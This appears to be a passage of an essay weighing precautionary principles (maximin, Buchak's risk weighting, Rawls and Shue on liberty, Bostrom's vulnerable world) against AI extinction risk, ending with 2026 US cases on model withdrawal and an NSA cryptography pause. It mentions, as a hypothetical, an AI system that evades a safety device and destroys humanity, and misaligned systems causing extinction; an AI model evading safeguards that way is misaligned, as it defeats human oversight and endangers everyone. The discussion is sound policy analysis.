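Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5 per cent. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that a scientific barrier or a ban will hold must also be at least 75 per cent sure of safe goals or oversight to get the risk down to 5 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The calculation is a good way to expose hidden optimism. But the result depends on how many ways of surviving one lists, and Cappelen and colleagues allow that there may be others. Two more, each with an even chance of working, would cut the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25 to about 1.6 per cent.

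People know a little about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, in which people can give a range but cannot say where in it the truth lies. Maximin's condition that nobody has reliable probabilities is partly met, but an expert who put the risk between 1 and 50 per cent would be ignoring that estimate by using maximin.

### How realistic a threat must be

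Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic also reintroduces probabilities. Dismissing a disaster as unrealistic means judging that its probability is very low, so regulators have to decide how low a probability must be before they can ignore the disaster.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe should be extremely low, because worse disasters must be less likely before people can safely ignore them. He suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks a technology that threatens the species should be at least that safe. Even at that level, a single gamble with 8 billion lives would kill 800 people on average. It is unclear what corresponds to one flight for AI, and a limit of one in 10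 million for each new model would be much looser than the same limit for the whole technology.

Experts disagree about whether the threat deserves this attention. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn that focusing on extinction may distract people from the harm AI is doing to society now. Price accepts that leading scientists are on both sides but thinks their burdens of proof are unequal. If the worried scientists are wrong, society has wasted some effort, whereas if the others are wrong, everyone may die. People who want to set the danger aside therefore need to be very confident, and should allow for the chance that they are mistaken.

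This is a strong argument for investigating the danger but a weaker one for any particular precaution, since an investigation does little harm and a worldwide ban might do a lot. The low threshold also applies to dangers that AI might prevent, such as engineered diseases.

### What people would give up

Gardiner could argue that stabilising emissions was affordable, but it is much harder to argue that people care little about the possible gains from advanced AI. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Some people would die without these gains, which is why Bostrom's simplest model favours launching superintelligence even at a 97 per cent risk of catastrophe.

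How much people care about gains above a guaranteed minimum depends on their conception of the good. A monk may care very little about cheaper goods or an extra century of life. A dying patient cares enormously about a cure that arrives this year and has little reason to be content with the guaranteed minimum, which for them is an early death.

A precaution that only briefly postpones the benefits could meet Rawls's condition for many people, but a permanent ban would meet it for very few. A healthy 30-year-old who expects to receive the same treatments five years later, for example, may lose very little by waiting. The condition would also be easier to meet if narrower AI systems could provide most of the cures.

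### When every option might end in extinction

Extinction is plainly an outcome that most people could hardly accept. But Rawls also assumed that maximin would lead the chooser to a safe option with a tolerable minimum, and for AI there may be no such option:

| | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI now | Cures and abundance soon | Extinction, because the system is misaligned |
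| Delay for ten years | Cures and abundance later | Extinction, because a rival builds a misaligned system first or the delay fails to make AI safe |
| Ban it | Life continues much as it is | Extinction, through a secret AI project, an engineered disease or a nuclear war |

All three options have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally. It would do so even if building carried a 30 per cent risk of extinction and a ban only 0.1 per cent. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics. Many policies would make the worst pandemic less likely, but none rules it out, so maximin gives a policymaker no way to choose between them.

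The bottom row is plausible. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a ban on dangerous AI would have to last for thousands of years, even though every country would be tempted to break it. Their argument that AI is dangerous is therefore also a reason to think a ban might fail.

A defender of maximin could try to break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes. Perhaps building could lead to a permanent tyranny, and a ban only to a nuclear war from which survivors recover. That would favour the ban, but it would be strange to choose based entirely on these lesser dangers and ignore how likely each option is to kill everyone.

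Regulators could instead leave out extinction under a ban as unrealistic. Suppose they ignore any risk below 1 per cent, and the risk of extinction is 2 per cent if the AI is built and 0.9 per cent if it is banned. Maximin then favours the ban, because its worst outcome is better. But if a new study raised the ban's risk to 1.1 per cent, extinction would count as the worst outcome of both options, and they would be tied again. A rule for such an important decision should not depend on so small a change.

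On one reading, Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity covers only the dangers that people create by building AI. Counting only those dangers would also break the tie, but it could leave humanity in more danger overall. The sensible way to break the tie is to compare how likely extinction is under each option, which means returning to the disputed probabilities.

### Harsanyi's flight and Sunstein's budget

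The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, someone in New York has to choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which they can reach only by plane. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, and the worst outcome of staying is a dull job, so maximin favours staying, however safe the flight. Harsanyi thought the parties in the original position should instead maximise expected utility, treating themselves as equally likely to turn out to be anyone in society.

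The best reply to Harsanyi's example is that Rawls's conditions exclude it, because airlines know roughly how often planes crash and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. This avoids the absurd result by restricting maximin to unusual choices. Sunstein adds that Harsanyi's alternative is arbitrary if people know nothing about the probabilities, because they have no more reason to treat the outcomes as equally likely than to assume anything else. The example also relies on Harsanyi's assumption that nothing in New York is likely to kill the person who stays. If a bus might kill them there, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, and maximin favours neither, as in the AI case.

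Sunstein also objects that maximin can misdirect a limited budget. Suppose a society faces 1,000 hazards that each carry an unknown chance of catastrophe, and another 1,000 that are less severe but still very bad, some of them 90 per cent likely to happen. Removing any of these hazards is expensive. A society that followed maximin would start with the possible catastrophes, and could run out of money before it dealt with any of the disasters that were almost certain to happen.

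A defender might answer that only a handful of known dangers could plausibly kill everyone, so a rich country can afford to work on all of them. This is reasonable as long as each precaution has a limit, but maximin sets no limit because the risk of extinction never reaches zero.

Sunstein accepts maximin in some cases. He would ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and what people would lose by avoiding it. For example, one option's outcomes might range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. The chance at 15 may be worth taking if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, but caution makes more sense if it is the difference between life and death. People can often answer these questions without exact probabilities. He considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, when an unknown chance of catastrophe makes it unwise to wait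 for more evidence.

### Peterson's charge of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precautionary rules contradict other principles that nearly everyone accepts. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends Peterson's two main results to cases in which people cannot compare every pair of probabilities or every pair of options.

The first result concerns a rule with two parts. If one option is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, choose the other one, and if they are equally likely to, treat them as equally good. Suppose that two treaties each leave a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe:

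| | Extinction | Collapse with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| First treaty | 3% | 1% |
| Second treaty | 1% | 3% |

According to the rule, the treaties are equally good. But if extinction is worse than collapse, the second treaty is clearly better, because it makes extinction less likely. Defenders can avoid this contradiction by dropping the rule's second part, and Stewart grants that some would.

Peterson's other result is harder to avoid. It concerns a more modest rule, which rejects an option only if it is sufficiently more likely than another to cause an equally bad catastrophe and neither probability is negligible. Suppose one policy keeps everybody in poverty and pain with a 1 per cent risk of extinction, while another lets them flourish with a 2 per cent risk. If that difference is large enough for the rule to apply, the rule forbids the second policy, however good the lives it offers.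 Anyone who would accept even one such trade has to give up the rule.

The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson wrongly assumes a common scale on which people can weigh fatal outcomes against others. Daniel Steel objected that any claim about how much benefit would exactly offset a given increase in danger is arbitrary. Stewart shows that neither assumption is needed. The contradiction arises if the more dangerous option is acceptable in even one pair of options, whether or not people can compare the two precisely.

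A defender could deny that such a pair exists, but this comes close to giving safety lexical priority whenever the difference in risk is large enough. It is better to change the rule so that bad outcomes get extra weight but don't always determine the choice.

### One release or the whole programme

Precautionary rules can also give different answers depending on how people divide up the decision. Vredenburgh makes this point in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), drawing on work by Johanna Thoma. Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and each new AI system adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. A regulator who reviews the systems one at a time will approve 200 of them, even though the rule forbids the programme as a whole, which carries a risk of about 2 per cent.

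The rule doesn't determine which regulator is right, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given their record on climate change. But the longer view seems clearly right for someone who cares about survival, because extinction is just as bad whether it results from 200 small risks or one large one. A government could limit the total risk and count each developer's share against that limit, as some countries do with carbon emissions. It would have to estimate the risk from each system, so the limit would depend on probabilities too.

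Looking at single decisions can mislead people in another way. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the device and destroys humanity. If the city had been lost, governments might have banned the technology in time. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban, though they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

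Vredenburgh is sceptical of relying on accidents. A regulator who relaxed the rules in the hope that a disaster would lead to a ban would treat the victims merely as a means of saving others. The disaster would also have to be bad enough to produce the ban but not so bad that nobody recovered. And some dangers may give no warning. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes sudden catastrophes from ones that build up as AI weakens many connected systems. Vredenburgh compares the second kind to a financial crisis in which banks with too little cash keep borrowing from one another, so they appear sound until they fail together. She recommends looking for hidden weaknesses, as central banks do when they test how lenders would cope with a shock.

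### Extra weight for worse outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a more moderate form of caution. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people can agree on every probability and value and still differ in how much attention they pay to the worse possibilities. In a simple version of her theory, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome, as in Pettigrew's model. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and there are two options:

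| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Ordinary expected value | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 90% | 100 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.9² × 100 = 81 |
| Launch later | 96% | 90 | 0.96 × 90 = 86.4 | 0.96² × 90 ≈ 82.9 |

Someone who maximises expected value would launch now, while the cautious person would wait. But the cautious person would launch now if the benefits were large enough, unlike someone who follows maximin. Buchak regards maximin as unreasonable because it ignores better outcomes. She tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of the possibilities up to about five times as much as the better half. Her theory also satisfies the principles that Peterson used against precautionary rules.

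Buchak thinks people should be especially cautious when they choose for others whose attitude to risk they do not know. For example, a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken should get the passengers' permission before setting off, but does not need permission to fix them and arrive late. She argues that because we cannot ask future people what risks they would accept, climate policy should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be.

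This argument applies to an AI developer that takes risks with billions of strangers. It works less well for future people in the case of extinction, because people who never exist will not suffer the bad outcome. It also does not favour delay for everyone alive, because even a very cautious patient has nothing to lose from an early launch if they will certainly die before a later one.

Buchak's theory takes the probabilities as given. A later paper by Buchak, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes this kind of caution from pessimism about unknown probabilities. When the probabilities are unknown, Stewart discusses a rule under which one first keeps only the options that are best on at least one credible estimate of the probabilities. One then calculates each remaining option's expected value on the estimate least favourable to that option, and chooses the option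 with the highest result.

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist are both credible, and an entrepreneur values the outcomes as follows:

| | Value if humanity survives | Optimist's risk | Pessimist's risk | Expected value (optimist) | Expected value (pessimist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 2% | 30% | 98 | 70 |
| Delay | 95 | 1% | 10% | 94.1 | 85.5 |
| Ban | 60 | 3% | 6% | 58.2 | 56.4 |

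The entrepreneur discards the ban because it is not the best option on either estimate. The entrepreneur then chooses delay, because its lower figure is 85.5 and that of building now is 70. To a monk who valued a world without advanced AI at 95, the ban would be worth 92.2 on the optimist's estimate and 89.3 on the pessimist's, so the monk would keep it in the first step and choose it in the second. Two people can therefore use the same cautious rule and the same forecasts and still disagree about whether to ban AI.

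The second step gives a lot of power to the gloomiest forecaster whom people consider credible. If one more expert put the risk at 90 per cent for building now and 50 per cent for delay, and agreed with the pessimist about the ban, even the entrepreneur would have to choose the ban. A thousand dissenting experts would not change that. The rule needs a limit, and Sunstein's question about what people would lose provides one.

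The precautionary rule that can be defended is therefore much weaker than maximin. Governments should judge whole programmes of AI development over the range of credible estimates and discard options that no estimate favours. They should then give the pessimistic estimates extra weight, unless this would sacrifice a great deal if the other estimates are right. The rule supports a delay that sacrifices little and might prevent a catastrophe. It supports a long or permanent ban only if well-supported estimates put the danger very high, or if people care little about what they would lose.

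Phillips-Robins proposes a way to build similar caution into American government. He rejects the precautionary principle and wants federal agencies to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to add a detailed qualitative argument whenever a policy affects the risk of catastrophe. He also wants the president to order agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field, including experts' estimates and how uncertain those estimates are.

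One reason to require a written argument is that extreme events can be much more common than standard statistics suggest. If American share prices had followed the usual bell curve, their largest monthly rise in 150 years would have been about 16 per cent, but it was 50.3 per cent. The other reason is that a tiny, uncertain probability multiplied by an enormous loss can outweigh everything else in a calculation. Under this proposal, an agency that wanted to restrict an AI system could not rely on such a calculation alone, and would have to explain how the system might cause a catastrophe and why the restriction would help prevent it.

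## When protecting survival costs liberty

An agency that can explain how restricting AI would help prevent a catastrophe still has to justify the restriction to the people it affects. Some of them will lose money, which the state could repay. Others may lose the freedom to do research, publish what they find or talk in private, and in Rawls's ranking no payment can make up for losing a basic liberty. But people have to be alive to exercise any liberty, so a government might claim that survival comes first.

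### Limiting liberty for the sake of liberty

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls allows governments to limit a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty. The limit must either strengthen the system of liberties that everyone shares or, if it leaves some people with less liberty than others, be acceptable to those with less. For example, a government may conscript people if the country needs soldiers to defend liberty itself, but it may not conscript them to build motorways, however much richer the motorways would make everyone.

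Whether preventing extinction meets the condition depends on how humanity would end. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone seems to meet it easily, because the dead have no liberties. An attacker who killed everyone would also violate their liberty directly, since Rawls's revised list of basic liberties includes freedom from physical assault. But if people gradually stopped having children, nobody would lose the freedom to speak, vote or worship. Rawls's rule would then forbid a government to make anyone have children, even to save the species.

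A government could also stretch this reasoning to cover almost anything. A chemistry lesson or a private conversation might conceivably contribute to a disaster that ended every liberty, so perhaps the state should supervise both. But a government that cared only about liberty would still have to count what it was taking away. Suppose a law lowers the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent and permanently removes a fraction *c* of everyone's liberty. The expected amount of liberty rises only if

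0.91 × (1 − *c*) > 0.90,

which is true when *c* is below about 1.1 per cent. A law that lowered the risk by one in a billion could take away only about a billionth of people's liberty. Nobody could do this sum exactly. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1973 that people cannot compare liberties by their extent alone and have to judge how much each one is worth. Even so, a limit "for the sake of liberty" has to leave people with more liberty than they would otherwise expect to have.

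Rawls adds that a government may limit freedom of conscience only if it reasonably expects damage to public order, based on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept. In *Political Liberalism*, he says that suspending free political speech would require a crisis in which free institutions could no longer work or protect themselves. These standards are demanding for AI because experts' estimates of the danger differ so widely. A defender of restrictions could answer that people need to accept only the kind of evidence, not the conclusion. That is reasonable, but restrictions still could not rest on evidence that the public never sees.

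Liberty has priority only under reasonably favourable conditions. In *Justice as Fairness in a Broken World*, Arvan (2014) considers a world without enough food and water for everyone. The philosopher Tim Mulgan argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would agree to a lottery for the means of survival. Arvan replies that the losers could not be expected to go along with it, and that people behind the veil would prefer equal opportunities to earn a share by helping others survive. In such a world, the need to survive would determine what rights people had. But a country that merely fears an AI catastrophe still has food, courts and elections, so its government cannot yet appeal to this exception.

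### Security and liberty as basic rights

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue avoids ranking survival against liberty by arguing that both include basic rights, meaning rights without which people cannot enjoy any others. He counts physical security as basic because anyone who can beat up voters can make the right to vote worthless. He also includes subsistence, which means enough food, clean water and shelter to live, and some liberties, such as freedom of movement and effective participation in the decisions that affect one's security and subsistence. People under a kindly dictator may be safe, but they have no *right* to safety, because they cannot insist on it if the dictator changes policy.

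Security and participation therefore depend on each other. Shue allows other rights to be limited when a basic right requires it, but does not allow a basic right to be limited for the sake of other rights. A company's right to sell a new AI model could be limited to keep people safe, but not the public's right to find out about the restriction and campaign against it, because people who cannot demand safety have it only as long as someone chooses to provide it.

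Shue also limits the right to security to protection against "standard threats", which are common, serious and preventable, rather than every conceivable danger. An AI catastrophe would be serious and might be preventable, but it has never happened. Still, governments test new drugs and aircraft before they have killed anyone, so dangerous new products are a familiar kind of threat, even when the particular danger is new.

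This account works well if people can have both security and liberty, but it helps much less if they must choose between extinction and tyranny, a choice philosophers debated during the Cold War.

### Tyranny or annihilation

In *The Future of Mankind* (published in German in 1958 and in English in 1961), the philosopher Karl Jaspers wrote that the atom bomb threatened life itself, while totalitarian rule threatened everything that made life worth living. He thought people might have to risk annihilation to keep their freedom. Soldiers had always risked their own lives for freedom, but Jaspers applied the idea to humanity as a whole, a gamble that Jonas forbids.

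The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued over the same choice in the American magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. Russell held that even Communist rule over the whole world would be better than a nuclear war that wiped out humanity, because tyranny, unlike extinction, would eventually end. Hook thought the West should refuse to surrender, even if that risked war.

In a letter of January 1958 (*Bertrand Russell on Negotiations*), Russell called for an agreed end to nuclear tests, followed by talks on abolishing hydrogen bombs under neutral inspectors, perhaps from India and Sweden. He did not propose surrender, though his opponents often presented it as his policy. *Christianity Today* quoted a report in *Time* that he expected nuclear disarmament to bring Communist domination and preferred this to the prospect of nuclear war.

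In *Partisan Review*, Hook (1962) called the view that the West had to choose between war and surrender "patently absurd", since the balance of terror had so far prevented both. He warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead".

Russell and Hook disagreed mainly about whether people could ever overthrow a world tyranny. Hook gave three reasons to think they could not. Resistance to Hitler had depended on other countries that were free or at least hostile to him. A Communist regime would set up a false underground to trap its opponents. Finally, a regime with the only nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resisters or be destroyed. Hook added that anyone who had accepted surrender to avoid annihilation would have to give up the resisters for the same reason.

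A simple comparison shows how much depends on this. Assume that surrender certainly leads to tyranny, and that resistance preserves freedom unless it ends in annihilation. Count a free future as worth 100, and count both extinction and permanent tyranny as worth 0. If *r* is the probability that the tyranny eventually ends, surrender is worth 100*r*, leaving aside the years people spend under it. If *d* is the risk of annihilation, resistance is worth 100 × (1 − *d*). Resistance is therefore better when

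*d* < 1 − *r*.

To avoid the tyranny, someone who is 90 per cent sure that it would end should accept up to a 10 per cent risk of annihilation. Someone who is only 20 per cent sure could accept up to 80 per cent. Both limits are lower if life under a permanent tyranny is better than annihilation.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 supports Russell less than it seems to, since Caplan attributes it mainly to the existence of freer countries, and Hook was describing a world with none left. The West avoided both war and surrender, as Hook said it could, but it may have been lucky. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, reports that President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Obedient AI soldiers would strengthen Hook's argument, because a regime that had them would not need traps or ultimatums.

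### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Russell and Hook were worried about a few governments with expensive weapons. Bostrom asks what would happen if almost anyone could cause destruction on that scale. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, physics might have allowed anybody to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could then have closed physics departments and confiscated batteries, but sooner or later someone would have leaked or rediscovered the method.

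The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests conflict.
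- People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four kinds of vulnerability, which need different remedies:

| Vulnerability | Example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
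| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Near-total surveillance |
| Powerful states gain from causing it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Strong global governance |
| Many people each do a little harm | Much worse global warming | Global agreements that countries can enforce |
| A new technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More caution, if everyone shows it |

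Near-total surveillance would be necessary only in extreme cases, where destruction is easy, the ingredients are everywhere and there is no defence. In those cases, milder measures would achieve little. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because with some weapons one person could cause the destruction. If some states refused to watch their own citizens closely enough, the world would also need strong global governance.

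Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI systems interpret the recordings and send anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other people and AI systems monitor the officers. If the scheme cost about $140 per person a year, covering everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world income.

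Such a system could cause a catastrophe of its own. Bostrom acknowledges that a despot could use it to suppress rebellion, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure", since no other country could show a better way to live. Even if nobody switched the system on, it would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests reducing this danger by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and showing officials only the information they need. But he thinks waiting is dangerous too, because people might need protection within days of discovering a black ball. Building a system carefully in calm times might also keep people from building a worse one in a panic.

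These are good reasons to plan ahead, but they do not show that surveillance would be the lesser evil. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or more than halves the world economy for over a decade. That would be worse than any war in history, but the survivors could rebuild, whereas people might never escape a tyranny. Justifying an irreversible surveillance state requires the stronger hypothesis that a black ball would end humanity or keep destroying every civilisation that recovered. Caplan also roughly guesses that a single world government would raise the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime from 0.1 to 25 per cent. If such a regime is as bad as extinction, world government would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to offset this. A body that controlled only the most dangerous technologies would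 presumably add less risk of totalitarianism.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable, because he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Past damage is weak evidence about weapons that do not exist yet, but his warning against designing policy around extreme cases is sound. Constant surveillance might make enemies of some people who would otherwise have posed no threat.

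Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain biology laboratories. They could also have a few supervised companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own the machines. Neither rule would affect the monk, and they would affect an entrepreneur only if the business was in biotechnology.

### Four tests for emergency powers

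International law already has standards for limiting liberty in an emergency. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a government may suspend some rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It must proclaim the emergency officially and go only as far as is "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". It may never suspend certain rights, such as freedom of thought and freedom from torture. The UN committee that interprets the treaty added in 2001 that emergency measures must be temporary. These standards suggest four questions about any restriction meant to prevent an AI catastrophe:

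- **Necessity.** Would a milder measure work as well?
- **Proportionality.** Does the measure reduce the danger enough to justify the liberty it takes away?
- **Time limit.** Does it end by a fixed date unless somebody makes the case for renewing it?
- **Power to undo.** Can people outside the government learn about the measure, challenge it and get it reversed?

Time limits matter because institutions are hard to remove. As Schmidt and Barrett point out, past decisions constrain later ones, sometimes for centuries. The power to undo a measure matters even more, because governments will sometimes misjudge the danger and people need that power to correct the mistake. The High-tech Panopticon might be necessary in an extreme case, but people probably couldn't undo it, because it would also watch anyone organising to abolish it.

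### Two American cases from 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on 1 July. Officially, the government had only a voluntary framework for examining models before release, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but praises the government's work with the companies on encryption as smart and proactive.

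The other case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. A later article, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), summarises a Reuters report that Google had paused too. Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules but had not settled on them. Under these rules, people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry would need security clearances, commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see important findings first. On 8 December, the NSA pushed back on the reports that it had asked for a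 pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The two measures and the proposed rules do differently on the four tests:

| | Withdrawal of two models | Reported pause in research | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Outsiders cannot judge | Disputed | Harder to show than for a pause |
| Proportionality | Modest cost, unknown benefit | Modest cost if it is short | Much higher cost, with more people affected |
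| Time limit | Ended after 19 days | None reported | None reported |
| Power to undo | The models came back | The companies could resume, but the public did not know | Depends on who would enforce them |

The government has disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether the withdrawal was necessary. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. The withdrawal was brief and may have been a sensible precaution, but it fails Rawls's test of evidence because citizens have not seen the government's reasons and so cannot assess them.

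There is more public evidence about cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models had led their researchers to flaws in some of the encryption used online. They described the flaws as no immediate threat to the public and did not mention a pause. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that the NSA called the flaws "a significant threat", while a statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but not immediate. In that case the best response is to replace the vulnerable encryption quickly, which the government has asked organisations to do.

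Broken encryption would not in itself end humanity, so the argument from survival gives this pause little support. Rawls's rule may support it more strongly, because encryption protects private conversation, and a brief limit on a few companies' research could protect that freedom for everyone.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but she argues against slowing the research itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes a blunter version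 of this last point, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

If Goldwasser is right, a milder measure is available, so the pause fails the test of necessity. Anthropic and OpenAI have already restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods. Her argument is strong against a long pause, because rivals would probably make the same discoveries in the meantime, but weaker against a short one. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and China could not steal results the companies had not yet produced. Even a few months could help if American companies are well ahead and organisations use the time to change their encryption.

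The proposed rules would be harder to defend. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so if it saw every new weakness first, it would sometimes have a reason to keep one secret and use it. Requiring clearances would also exclude many of the independent and foreign researchers who could tell whether the agency was exaggerating the danger.

A company can refuse an informal request more easily than a law, but such a request is harder for anyone else to challenge. VandeHei says the government and the companies kept their discussions about encryption secret for months. A written order with an expiry date would be easier to challenge, even if its technical details stayed classified. Judges or members of Congress with security clearances could examine the evidence, and the government could publish it once the weaknesses no longer mattered. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to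 finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. If the order expired then, the NSA would have to justify extending it.
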